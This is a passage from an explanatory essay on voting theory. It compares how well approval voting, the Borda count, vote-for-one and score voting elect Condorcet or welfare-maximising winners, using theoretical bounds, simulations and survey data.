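C won on approvals, but whether C beats A depends on which of the two B's supporters prefer, and they could have shown this only by approving a second candidate. A's support against C is the 37.9 percent who rank A first plus those who rank B first and A second. That second group could be between 0 and 14.5 percent of the electorate, since only 14.5 percent rank C last. C therefore gets between 47.6 and 62.1 percent against A, and wins unless nearly two thirds of B's supporters prefer A to C.

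The Borda result has no such gap, because a Borda score depends only on how often voters put a candidate in each place. In the model, a candidate's average Borda score in a three-way race is the share of one-yes ballots that name the candidate plus the share of two-yes ballots that do. This gives C 1.29 points per voter, A 1.08 and B 0.63, however B's supporters rank the other two. The lack of a gap also explains how the 1998 study's conclusions could be firmer for Borda winners than for Condorcet winners.

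### Checks against rankings

In a few elections, voters supplied rankings as well as approvals, so the approval winner can be checked against pairwise majorities without modeling the missing preferences. *A nail-biting election* (Brams and Fishburn, 2001) describes the Society for Social Choice and Welfare's first competitive election for president. The approval winner was not the Condorcet winner, who also won the Borda count. This appears to be the society's election in the table above, where A had 32 approvals and C had 30.

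If a majority actually preferred C to A, both models got it wrong. Each makes A the Condorcet winner, and the size-independent model has A beating C by 59 percent to 41. But only four voters approved exactly two candidates, and their ballots are that model's only information about who comes last. The model would then have the majority wrong even though the election passed its test. Brams and Fishburn consider the contest a toss-up in which nobody can say who should have won. They also report that approvals and the Borda count elected the same people to the society's council, in almost the same order.

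The Public Choice Society's 2006 presidential election, which had five candidates, was just as close. *Dead heat* (Brams, Hansen and Orrison, 2006) found that two of the losing candidates, including the apparent Condorcet winner, might have won under different rules. Most voters hadn't ranked every candidate, so the pairwise majorities are also uncertain. In Grenoble, by contrast, Hamon led clearly in approvals and was also the Condorcet winner. Three elections are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the expectation that approvals are a worse guide to majorities when the approval race is tight.

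American surveys also suggest how much the missing preferences could matter. The National Election Studies asked people to rate presidential candidates from 0 to 100. For four elections with three major candidates, Regenwetter and colleagues counted a preference only if the two ratings differed by more than a chosen threshold. In 1968 and 1992, the majority order was the same at every threshold. In 1980, Carter beat Reagan when they counted all differences, but Reagan beat Carter when they counted only differences of more than about 30 points. In 1996, Clinton beat Dole when they counted all differences, but Dole beat Clinton at thresholds from 50 to 84 points.

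An approval count omits preferences by a different rule, but if voters' approval thresholds are random, it too tends to omit weak preferences. Ignoring weak preferences could have changed the majority winner in two of these four elections.

### Whether the approval winner could win with rankings

Terzopoulou, Lang and Zwicker (2025), in *Approval compatible voting rules*, approach the missing order without assuming how likely any ranking is. They start with a set of approval ballots and consider every set of rankings that fits, meaning that each voter ranks everyone she approved above everyone she didn't. They then ask whether an approval winner could also win under a given rule for counting rankings. Three of their conditions are enough to sort the common rules:

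- *Positive compatibility:* for any approval ballots and any approval winner, at least one set of fitting rankings makes that candidate win, perhaps in a tie.
- *Obvious compatibility:* the approval winner wins whenever every voter ranks that candidate as high as her approval ballot allows, in whatever order she ranks the others.
- *Joint compatibility:* if several candidates tie on approvals, some set of fitting rankings makes them all win together. To avoid failures that arise only because ballots can't be split, one may first copy every ballot the same number of times. (Terzopoulou and colleagues call this fractional uniform positive approval compatibility.)

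Two voters are enough to show the differences. One approves only A and the other approves B and C, so all three candidates tie with one approval each.

Under vote-for-one, A gets the first voter's vote and B or C gets the second's. A can tie for first place, so this example doesn't rule out positive compatibility. But B and C must split the second voter's support, so even if the ballots are copied, the two together get only as many votes as A. Joint compatibility fails because they can't both tie with A.

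The Borda count fails obvious compatibility. Under it, the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A give each candidate two points, so all three tie for the win. If the second voter swaps B and C, B gets three points and beats A, although both voters have ranked A as high as their approvals allow.

Now suppose the rule gives one point to each of a voter's top two candidates. B and C both get a point from the second voter, and one of them gets another from the first voter, who must give points to two candidates. A gets only one point and can't win under any rankings that fit the ballots, so even positive compatibility fails.

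| Rule for rankings | Positive | Obvious | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote-for-one, with or without a runoff, and instant-runoff voting | yes | yes | no |
| Borda count | yes | no | yes |
| One point to each of the top K candidates, with K at least 2 | no | no | no |

(With an even number of voters, the top row needs a slightly stronger condition to deal with pairwise ties.)

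The Condorcet rules pass because no candidate B can have a majority over an approval winner A if every voter ranks A as high as her ballot allows. The only voters who then prefer B to A are those who approved B and not A. Since A has at least as many approvals as B, at least as many voters approved A and not B. Voters who approved both or neither also rank A higher.

That argument assumes that voters prefer A whenever their ballots leave the preference open. In the 65-ballot example, A wins 50 to 15 because all 26 voters who approved both A and B or neither are counted for A. The unfavourable electorate, in which A loses both contests, fits the same ballots equally well. Passing these tests therefore shows that the approval winner *can* win with rankings, which is much weaker than showing that she *would* win.

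Even a clear approval result can leave out preferences that would change the winner under another voting rule. Suppose three voters approve only A and two approve only B and C. A wins with three approvals to two each for the others. Now suppose the same voters rank the candidates consistently with their approvals, and a Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second. A gets six points. B and C might get five and four, and A would still win. But if all five voters prefer B to C, B gets seven points and beats A.

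A stronger guarantee, that a rule based only on rankings never elects anyone who would have lost on approvals, is impossible. Suppose one voter ranks A first and B second, and another ranks B first and A second. If the first approves only A and the second approves both, A wins on approvals. If the first approves both and the second approves only B, B wins. The rankings are the same in both cases, so such a rule can't elect the approval winner in both.

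Terzopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case. A rule fails a condition if it violates that condition for even one set of ballots, however rare. They suggest calculating how often the winners coincide.

### Calculated chances of electing the Condorcet winner

Other theorists have calculated a related figure, Condorcet efficiency, which is the probability that a method elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Every such calculation needs an assumption about how common each kind of electorate is. Gehrlein and Lepelley (1998), in *The Condorcet Efficiency of Approval Voting*, assumed that all rankings are equally likely (impartial culture) and that the electorate is very large. They found that with three candidates and voters who each approve one or two, approval voting elects the Condorcet winner 75.7 percent of the time, exactly as often as vote-for-one.

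With three candidates, a ballot orders two of the three pairs whether it approves one candidate or two, so the number of voters who approve a second candidate makes no difference. Each ballot has a two-thirds chance of registering its voter's preference between A and B, and the correlation between her effect on A's approval lead and her effect on A's majority is √(2/3), or 0.82. Under the Borda count, the correlation is √(8/9), or 0.94, which raises the efficiency to 90.1 percent.

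With more than three candidates, how many a voter approves starts to matter, because approving about half of them puts the most pairs in order. Gehrlein and Lepelley found that approval voting then does better than vote-for-one but worse than a rule that makes everyone vote for exactly half the candidates.

Voter indifference greatly improves approval voting's Condorcet efficiency, the probability that it elects the candidate who beats every other by pairwise majority when such a candidate exists. *The Condorcet Efficiency Advantage that Voter Indifference Gives to Approval Voting* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2014) models electorates that mix voters who have strict rankings with voters who divide the candidates into two groups and are indifferent within each. Efficiency is 100 percent when all voters have two-group preferences, 90.4 percent when a tenth have strict rankings, and 81.3 percent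 when half do. It falls steeply at first because the candidates are nearly tied under impartial culture, so a few unrecorded preferences can reverse a majority.

Diss, Merlin and Valognes had earlier found mixtures of this kind in which approval voting did better than the Borda count. Gehrlein and Lepelley traced this to the assumption that voters who approve only their favourite would give their second choice no Borda points. If those voters instead give their second choice half a point on a scale from 0 to 1, the Borda count is always at least as good, and the two methods do equally well only when nobody has a strict ranking.

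Results change more when the candidates aren't nearly tied. Impartial anonymous culture, a common alternative to impartial culture, treats every possible tally of voter types as equally likely, so lopsided electorates are much more common. The table gives Condorcet efficiency for three candidates and very large electorates. The third row comes from Kamwa's *On two voting systems that combine approval and preferences* (2023), and the others come from Gehrlein and Lepelley.

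| Assumption | Approval voting | Vote-for-one | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture, one or two approvals | 75.7% | 75.7% | 90.1% |
| All tallies equally likely, one or two approvals | 75.6% | 84.8% | 90.6% |
| All tallies equally likely, one to three approvals | 64.6% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| All tallies equally likely within each type, half the voters see two groups, the rest approve one | 87.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

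The Borda figure hardly changes, while the approval figure ranges from 65 to 88 percent, mostly because of different assumptions about thresholds. In the second and third rows, the number of people who rank A first and approve one candidate varies independently of the number who rank A first and approve two. Some camps are therefore much more generous with approvals than others, and a larger electorate can't remove this bias. In the third row, many voters also approve everybody, so their ballots don't favor any candidate over another.

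The fourth row favours approval voting partly because Gehrlein and Lepelley assume that everyone with a strict ranking approves only one candidate. They assume this because the number of approvals made no difference under impartial culture, but it makes a large difference when all tallies are equally likely. Their figures for voters with strict rankings fall from 88.1 percent when everyone approves one candidate to 75.7 percent when half approve two and 63.0 percent when all approve two.

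Kamwa's figures also depend on how many voters approve only one candidate. Approval voting elects the Condorcet winner 53.8 percent of the time if no voters do, and 85.9 percent if three quarters do. In the second case, vote-for-one elects the Condorcet winner 87.1 percent of the time, so approval voting does well mainly because most voters are using it as vote-for-one. The St. Louis races of 2025 were close to that case, with 67 to 80 percent of voters approving only one candidate.

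Kamwa also looks at candidates whom more than half the voters rank first. Vote-for-one always elects such a candidate, while approval voting does so 81 percent of the time overall and 96 percent of the time when half the voters approve only one candidate.

Published estimates conflict on whether approval voting is more or less likely than vote-for-one to elect the Condorcet loser. Kamwa puts the risk at 9.0 percent for approval voting and 3.4 percent for vote-for-one. *A note on Approval Voting and electing the Condorcet loser* reports that approval voting is much less likely to do so, under assumptions also derived from impartial anonymous culture. Kamwa attributes the contrast to the different frameworks. Better estimates would need data on how voters' approvals vary with their rankings.

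## How much welfare is lost by asking only yes or no

The welfare lost by failing to elect the utilitarian winner can be large or small. In the running example, electing A instead of B gives the hundred voters 60 units of utility when they could have had 88, so the ratio of the best available total to the winner's total is 88/60, or about 1.5. If B were worth only 0.4 to the sixty, the ratio would be 64/60, or about 1.07. A voting method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any electorate that fits the assumptions. A distortion of 1 means the method always elects the utilitarian winner, and a distortion of 2 means the winner always has at least half the best total.

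### The worst case with one threshold

Most research on distortion replaces the 0-to-1 scale with one on which each voter's utilities add up to 1. Suppose everyone approves all candidates worth at least 0.1 to them, and everyone values a at 0.1 and b at 0.9. Both candidates get every vote. If a wins the tie-break, the voters get a ninth of the utility that b would have given them. The loss can be almost as large without a tie. If there were a thousand such voters and one more who likes only a, then a would win outright, and b would have given the voters about 8.9 times as much utility.

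Ebadian, Latifian and Shah, in *The Distortion of Approval Voting with Runoff*, work out how the loss depends on the threshold τ and the number of candidates m. With at least three candidates and a threshold no higher than 1/(m − 1), every way of counting the ballots that doesn't involve chance has a distortion of at least 1/τ − 1, which is 9 when τ is 0.1. Electing the candidate with the most approvals comes fairly close to this limit. If τ is at most 1/m, its distortion is no more than

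*1/τ + m − 1.*

To see why, let q be the number of approvals the winner gets from n voters. Those q voters each value the winner at τ or more, so the winner's total is at least qτ. The best candidate has at most q approvals, so it is worth at most 1 to q voters and less than τ to the other n − q. The ratio of the best candidate's total to the winner's is therefore at most [q + (n − q)τ]/(qτ), which equals 1/τ + n/q − 1. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, so she values at least one of the m candidates at 1/m or more. Everyone therefore approves somebody, so q is at least n/m, and the bound follows.

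With ten candidates and a threshold of 0.1, the winner always has at least a nineteenth of the best total. A threshold of 0.01 is much worse, with a distortion of at least 99, because a voter might value an approved candidate at anything from 0.01 to 1. A threshold of 0.2 is worse still. If every voter values nine candidates at 1/9 each and the tenth at 0, nobody approves anyone, all ten tie, and the tenth could be elected. The best guarantee comes from a threshold of about 1/m for m candidates. This is each voter's average utility when her utilities add up to 1, so using it is in effect Weber's rule of approving the above-average candidates.

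These guarantees require every voter to use the same threshold. Ebadian and colleagues note that no useful bound exists if thresholds differ, as they do in real approval elections. Suppose every voter values candidate b at 1 and all others at 0, but approves both a and b. Every ballot is sincere, yet a ties with b for first place despite giving voters no utility.

### Votes and thresholds chosen at random

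In *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) look for the best instructions to give voters who will follow them exactly. Their intended voters are cooperating machines, such as Mars rovers that have to agree on a plan but can transmit very little data. An instruction converts a voter's utilities into a vote without any knowledge of the other voters.

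If the instruction always converts the same utilities into the same approval ballot, the distortion is at least (m − 1)/2. Suppose fifty of a hundred voters value candidate a at 0 and the nine other candidates at 1/9 each. The instruction must make them reject a and approve at least one of the nine, say b, because otherwise a could win an election in which every voter had these utilities. If the other fifty voters value only a, b can tie for first place with 50 approvals, even though b's total utility is about 5.6 and a's is 50.

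Chance removes most of this loss. Caragiannis and Procaccia have each voter vote for a single candidate, picking each one with a probability equal to her utility for that candidate. A candidate's expected number of votes then equals the candidate's total utility, just as it does with random thresholds on the 0-to-1 scale. When there are at least as many voters as candidates, the distortion, which now compares the best total with the winner's expected total, grows no faster than the square root of m. A hundred times as many candidates therefore multiplies the bound by only ten. In large electorates the loss nearly disappears, because the distortion is at most

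*1/(1 − ε), where ε = 4√(m ln n / n),*

as long as ε is below 1. With ten candidates, this comes to 1.62 for 10,000 voters and 1.05 for a million. Pivato's theorems reach a similar conclusion for large electorates by treating the utilities as random instead of the votes.

A ballot with one yes is also a vote-for-one ballot, so this result does not support approval voting in particular. Being able to approve several candidates does help when there are very few voters. With two voters and 100 candidates, every instruction for vote-for-one has a distortion of at least 50.5. Under approval voting, each voter can flip a coin to decide whether to approve only her favourite or every candidate. At least a quarter of the time, the voter who values her favourite more approves only that candidate while the other approves everyone. The winner then has at least half the highest total welfare, so the distortion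 is at most 8 for any number of candidates.

Random thresholds also fix the worked case if each voter draws one separately. If each voter's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, about a tenth of the voters approve a and nine tenths approve b. If officials instead draw one threshold for everybody, a and b tie if it is below 0.1, and nobody approves either if it is above 0.9.

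Officials could also keep the same ballots and choose the winner partly at random. Ebadian and colleagues analyse a rule that elects the most approved candidate half the time and a randomly drawn candidate the other half. With m candidates and an approval threshold of 1/√m, its distortion is at most 4√m. For a hundred candidates this bound is 40, compared with 199 for ordinary approval voting with a threshold of 1/m. Voters are unlikely to accept a random draw half the time, but a much smaller chance of one also gives a bound proportional to √m, with a larger constant.

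### What a third grade adds

Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, study ballots with several thresholds, which sort the candidates into grades. They set the lowest threshold at 1/(2m) and make each of the others a fixed multiple of the one below it. They then score each candidate on each ballot by the lowest utility that the grade allows and elect whoever has the highest total.

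With ten candidates, the two thresholds are 0.05 and 0.22. In the worked case, b gets 0.22 from every voter and a gets 0.05, so b wins. This count underestimates utilities above 0.05 by a factor of at most 4.5. It ignores utilities below 0.05, but these make up at most half of the best candidate's total. By the same reasoning, the distortion with m candidates and t thresholds is at most 2(2m)^(1/t).

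| Grades on the ballot | Bound for 10 candidates | Bound for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 400 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 7.5 |

The bound in the first row is looser than it needs to be, since a single threshold at 1/m guarantees a distortion of at most 19 for ten candidates and 199 for a hundred. Compared with those bounds, adding a third grade cuts the bound by more than half for ten candidates and by a factor of seven for a hundred. Each further grade helps less. If the number of thresholds grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, the distortion never exceeds 8.

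The same bounds hold for committees of any size, whether a voter cares about all the members or only the one she likes best. For a single winner or a small committee, Latifian and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor. A randomized rule can achieve a bound of 2√m with only one threshold.

This is the strongest theoretical case for a longer scale, but it assumes that voters report their grades honestly and all use the same thresholds. Strategic voters in a large election would use only the top and bottom grades, and the advantage would disappear.

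### A runoff after the approval vote

In the St. Louis mayoral election of 2021, 44,571 people chose two finalists by approval voting, and 58,237 then voted in the runoff. Ebadian and colleagues show that adding a runoff makes the worst case much worse, even though it collects more information. With ten candidates and a threshold of 0.1, their upper bound on distortion rises from 19 to 200, and every deterministic rule that chooses the finalists from the approval ballots alone has a distortion of at least 49.

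The cause is the majority vote between the finalists. Suppose that 49 of 100 voters value candidate a at 1 and the other nine candidates at 0, while 51 value a at 0 and the other nine at 1/9 each. Candidate a has a total utility of 49 and each rival has about 5.7, but a loses to any of them by 51 to 49, so a would lose even if officials knew every utility exactly. Ebadian and colleagues suggest letting each finalist win with a probability equal to their share of the runoff vote, which makes the distortion grow at the same rate as under ordinary approval voting.

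In their simulations of average elections, however, majority runoffs almost always produced more welfare than proportional ones, and they also did better than a single round. The simulations gave 200 artificial voters random utilities adding up to 1, and divided the voters among as many random rankings as there were candidates. Majority runoffs may therefore be the better choice in ordinary electorates, even though they can fail disastrously in a carefully constructed one.

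The best threshold on average was also about 2/m, twice the level that gives the best guarantee. Real voters may be closer to that threshold than to Weber's rule, since the typical threshold in Grenoble was about 1.8 times a typical voter's estimated average rating.

### Rankings under the same assumptions

A full ranking of ten candidates can carry more than twice as many bits as an approval ballot, but it gives a weaker guarantee of welfare. This guarantee is measured by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's. Ebadian and colleagues report that when each voter's utilities add up to 1, the lowest possible distortion for a deterministic rule using rankings grows in proportion to m², where m is the number of candidates. If voters instead approve every candidate whose utility to them is at least 1/m, it grows in proportion to m.

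An example with ninety voters and ten candidates shows why. Nine of the candidates are each the first choice of ten voters, and the tenth, b, is everybody's second choice. A count of rankings has to elect somebody, and either decision can go badly wrong:

- If it elects b, the voters may care only about their first choices, so that b is worth nothing to anyone.
- If it elects one of the others, say a, then a's ten supporters may value all ten candidates equally, at 0.1 each, while the other eighty value their favourite and b at 0.5 each. In that case, b has a total of 41 and a has 1.

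The rankings are the same in both cases, so no method of counting them can distinguish the two cases. Approval ballots with a threshold of 0.1 can, because b gets no approvals in the first case but gets all ninety and wins in the second. The approval ballots contain less information in total, but they show whether a second choice is worth anything, which is the information needed to pick the winner here.

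The number of bits in a ballot is therefore a poor guide to welfare. *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) examines the trade-off between distortion and the number of bits requested from voters, but the content of those bits matters as much as their number. In a large electorate, a randomized vote for one of ten candidates loses almost no welfare, while a full ranking can lose most of the welfare despite carrying more than six times as many bits.

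The advantage of approval ballots depends on the assumptions, though. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the count may use chance, rankings can also achieve a distortion proportional to √m, the same growth rate as approvals with one threshold. Rankings also do much better if voters and candidates have positions in a space and each voter wants a winner close to her own position. Distortion then compares the voters' total distance from the winner with the smallest possible total, and the best guarantee from rankings without using chance is a distortion of 3, however many candidates there are. Rankings also avoid the unlimited losses that are possible when approval voters choose their own thresholds, because a ranking doesn't depend on where voters draw a line.

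### Average losses

Worst cases show what preference information a ballot can miss, but they are a poor guide to ordinary elections. Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, calculated how effective different voting methods are on average at electing a candidate who represents the voters' preferences. He found that the Borda count is markedly more effective than vote-for-one with three or more candidates, and essentially as effective as any voting method can be with many candidates.

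Similar figures for approval voting are easy to derive if each voter's utility for each candidate is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. Weber's measure of success is the share of the possible gain over picking a winner at random that a voting method achieves. In a very large electorate, this share equals the correlation between the lead a voter's ballot gives one candidate over another and the difference between her utilities for the two.

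| Method and voter behaviour | Three candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Vote-for-one | 75% | 50% |
| Approval voting, random thresholds | 71% | 71% |
| Approval voting, above the voter's own average | 88% | 87% |
| Borda count | 87% | 95% |

With three candidates, approval voting under Weber's rule does slightly better than the Borda count, because voters put their thresholds in the wider of their two utility gaps. With ten candidates, the Borda count does better, because a ranking then contains much more detail. But the choice of threshold matters more than the choice between these two ballots. Random thresholds restore the lost detail in the total when candidates are clearly different, but they do worse than vote-for-one in a three-way race as close as this one.

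If everybody uses the same threshold t, the share works out as

*√(3t(1 − t)),*

however many candidates there are. A threshold of 0.5 captures 87 percent of the possible gain, 0.65 captures 83 percent and 0.75 captures 75 percent. Strict thresholds therefore cost something, though not a great deal. The amounts at stake are also small, as in Pivato's threshold model, because the candidates' averages are almost equal.

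### Why simulations disagree

Warren Smith, who advocates score voting, measures the loss as Bayesian regret, the average difference in total utility between the best candidate and the winner. On the usual scale, regret is 0 if a method always elects the utilitarian winner and 1 if it does no better than picking at random. Jameson Quinn's simulations use voter satisfaction efficiency, which reverses the scale, so that 100 percent is perfect and 0 is no better than a random pick.

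In simulations from 1999 and 2000, Smith varied the number of voters and candidates, the source of the utilities, the mix of honest and strategic voters, and how well voters knew their own utilities. Score voting had the lowest regret of about thirty methods, or tied for it within statistical error, in all 720 combinations. The test partly guarantees this result, because an honest score ballot reports something close to the utilities that Smith adds up to judge the winner. When voters are strategic, score ballots become much like approval ballots. An approval ballot can therefore match a score ballot in such a test, but it can hardly beat one. Quinn groups simulated voters into clusters with similar views, which is more realistic than giving each voter independent utilities, but still judges the results by total utility.

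Approval voting does worse in Darlington (2018), *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*. Darlington simulated 100,000 elections, each with 100 voters and ten candidates placed at random on a two-dimensional map of political opinion, most of them near the centre. Voters gave higher ratings to candidates closer to them. One method beat another in an election if its winner was closer to the voters' average position.

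Score voting came first of thirteen methods and approval voting came tenth. Seven of the methods above it use rankings, including the Borda count and four that always elect the Condorcet winner. But approval voting beat instant-runoff voting, picking the more central candidate in 34,441 elections and the less central one in 26,481.

Several features of this test work against approval voting. Darlington's voters approve only candidates they rate more than three quarters of the way from their lowest rating to their highest, which comes to about three of the ten. That threshold is strict, and the simulation didn't include a more lenient one. The test also penalises most ties, and whole-number approval totals from only a hundred voters tie much more often than sums of exact distances do. The test favours score voting, as Darlington acknowledges, because the simulated voters know exactly how far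 they are from each candidate. Darlington still rejects score voting, arguing that a small number of strategic voters could overturn a landslide.

An earlier set of simulations looks far worse for approval voting but is probably unreliable. *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All* (Darlington, 2016) simulates elections in which a fifth of the voters approve one candidate, a fifth approve two, and so on up to five. Approval voting elected the most central of ten candidates in 10,004 of 100,000 elections, about as often as a random draw would. Voting for a single candidate did so in 29,179. But these voters approve the candidates closest to them, and central candidates are close to more voters, so approval totals must be related to how central a candidate is. A programming error is a much more likely explanation than a flaw in approval voting. One of the 2018 simulations has nearly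 the same result, 10,005 out of 100,000, and deserves as little weight.

The choice of model also changes how the ranking methods compare. Minimax, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, won nearly all of Darlington's comparisons. But the Borda count beat minimax when Darlington added a quality that appeals to all voters, such as honesty or experience, and counted the candidate with the highest average rating as the best. Across the simulations, approval voting does better with sensible thresholds than with poorly placed ones, and honest score ballots do better than either. Otherwise, a method's position depends on how the programmer defines the best candidate and how the simulated voters decide whom to approve.

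### The same people with several ballots

Surveys use real voters instead of invented ones. *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) analyses a survey of 2,347 American adults taken in the last days of the 2016 presidential campaign. Half of them, chosen at random, saw four candidates: Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Gary Johnson and Jill Stein. The other half saw nine, including those four, Bernie Sanders, Ted Cruz and Michael Bloomberg. Everyone filled in four ballots in random order: a vote-for-one ballot, an approval ballot, a score ballot from 0 to 5, and an instant-runoff ballot with room for three names. They also rated from 0 to 5 how much they wanted each candidate elected, whatever the candidate's chances.

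With four candidates, Clinton won under every method, and the approval and score totals put all four in the same order. With nine, the methods disagreed about the winner:

| Candidate | Vote-for-one | Approval | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 31.4% | 39.8% | 2.32 |
| Sanders | 20.0% | 39.3% | 2.72 |
| Trump | 27.8% | 33.7% | 2.00 |
| Cruz | 9.7% | 21.5% | 1.93 |
| Johnson | 4.5% | 12.2% | 1.50 |
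| Bloomberg | 4.4% | 11.7% | 1.67 |
| McMullin | 1.7% | 7.6% | 1.36 |
| Stein | 0.3% | 5.1% | 1.21 |
| Castle | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.95 |

Clinton also won the instant runoff, which eliminated Sanders in third place. Sanders clearly won under score voting. He also had the highest average honest rating, and was both the Condorcet and Borda winner when Igersheim and colleagues converted those ratings into rankings. Approval voting produced a statistical tie, with Clinton half a percentage point ahead.

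The approval and score totals put 34 of the 36 pairs of candidates in the same order. The two exceptions are Clinton and Sanders, and Johnson and Bloomberg, and in each pair the approval totals are only about half a point apart. The totals differ more in the gaps between candidates than in their order. Trump and Cruz have nearly the same average score, but Trump's approval is 12 points higher.

If the scores are a fair measure of utility, electing Sanders would have produced 1.17 times as much welfare as electing Clinton (2.72 against 2.32). That ratio is far below the worst-case figures, although those use a different scale. The loss looks more serious when measured against a random pick from the nine candidates, because Clinton captures only about three fifths of the possible gain over that baseline. The ratio is the more useful description here, since a random winner is hardly a realistic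 alternative with candidates such as Darrell Castle on the list.

None of these ballots counted, and people's answers weren't entirely consistent. In the honest ratings, 54 percent preferred Sanders to Clinton, but on the instant-runoff ballots 51 percent ranked Clinton above Sanders. On the score ballots, Sanders averaged 0.37 points more than in the honest ratings, and Cruz 0.40 more, which may be mild exaggeration. Still, the two sets of grades were similar overall, and most people used grades other than 0 and 5.

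Comparing the two lists also shows that whether people approve a candidate depends on who else is on the ballot. Clinton's average score was 2.33 on the short list and 2.32 on the long one, but her approval fell from 50 percent to 40. Approval of Trump, Johnson and Stein fell by 6 to 9 points. Voters evidently thought no less of these candidates, but many withheld approval once the ballot included someone they liked better. About half of those who saw the long list approved only one name.

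The honest ratings help explain why the two kinds of total nearly always agreed. For each grade, Igersheim and colleagues counted how many people gave a candidate that grade or higher. In almost every pair, the same candidate was ahead at every grade. Such a candidate gets more approvals under any threshold that all voters share, and a higher total on any scale that rises with the grades. The one important exception was Clinton and Sanders. More people gave Clinton the top grade, but Sanders was ahead at the lower ones. Clinton would have won if everyone had approved only candidates they rated 5, and Sanders would have won with a more lenient threshold. In this electorate, a two-level ballot therefore left only one important comparison in doubt, but that comparison decided the winner.
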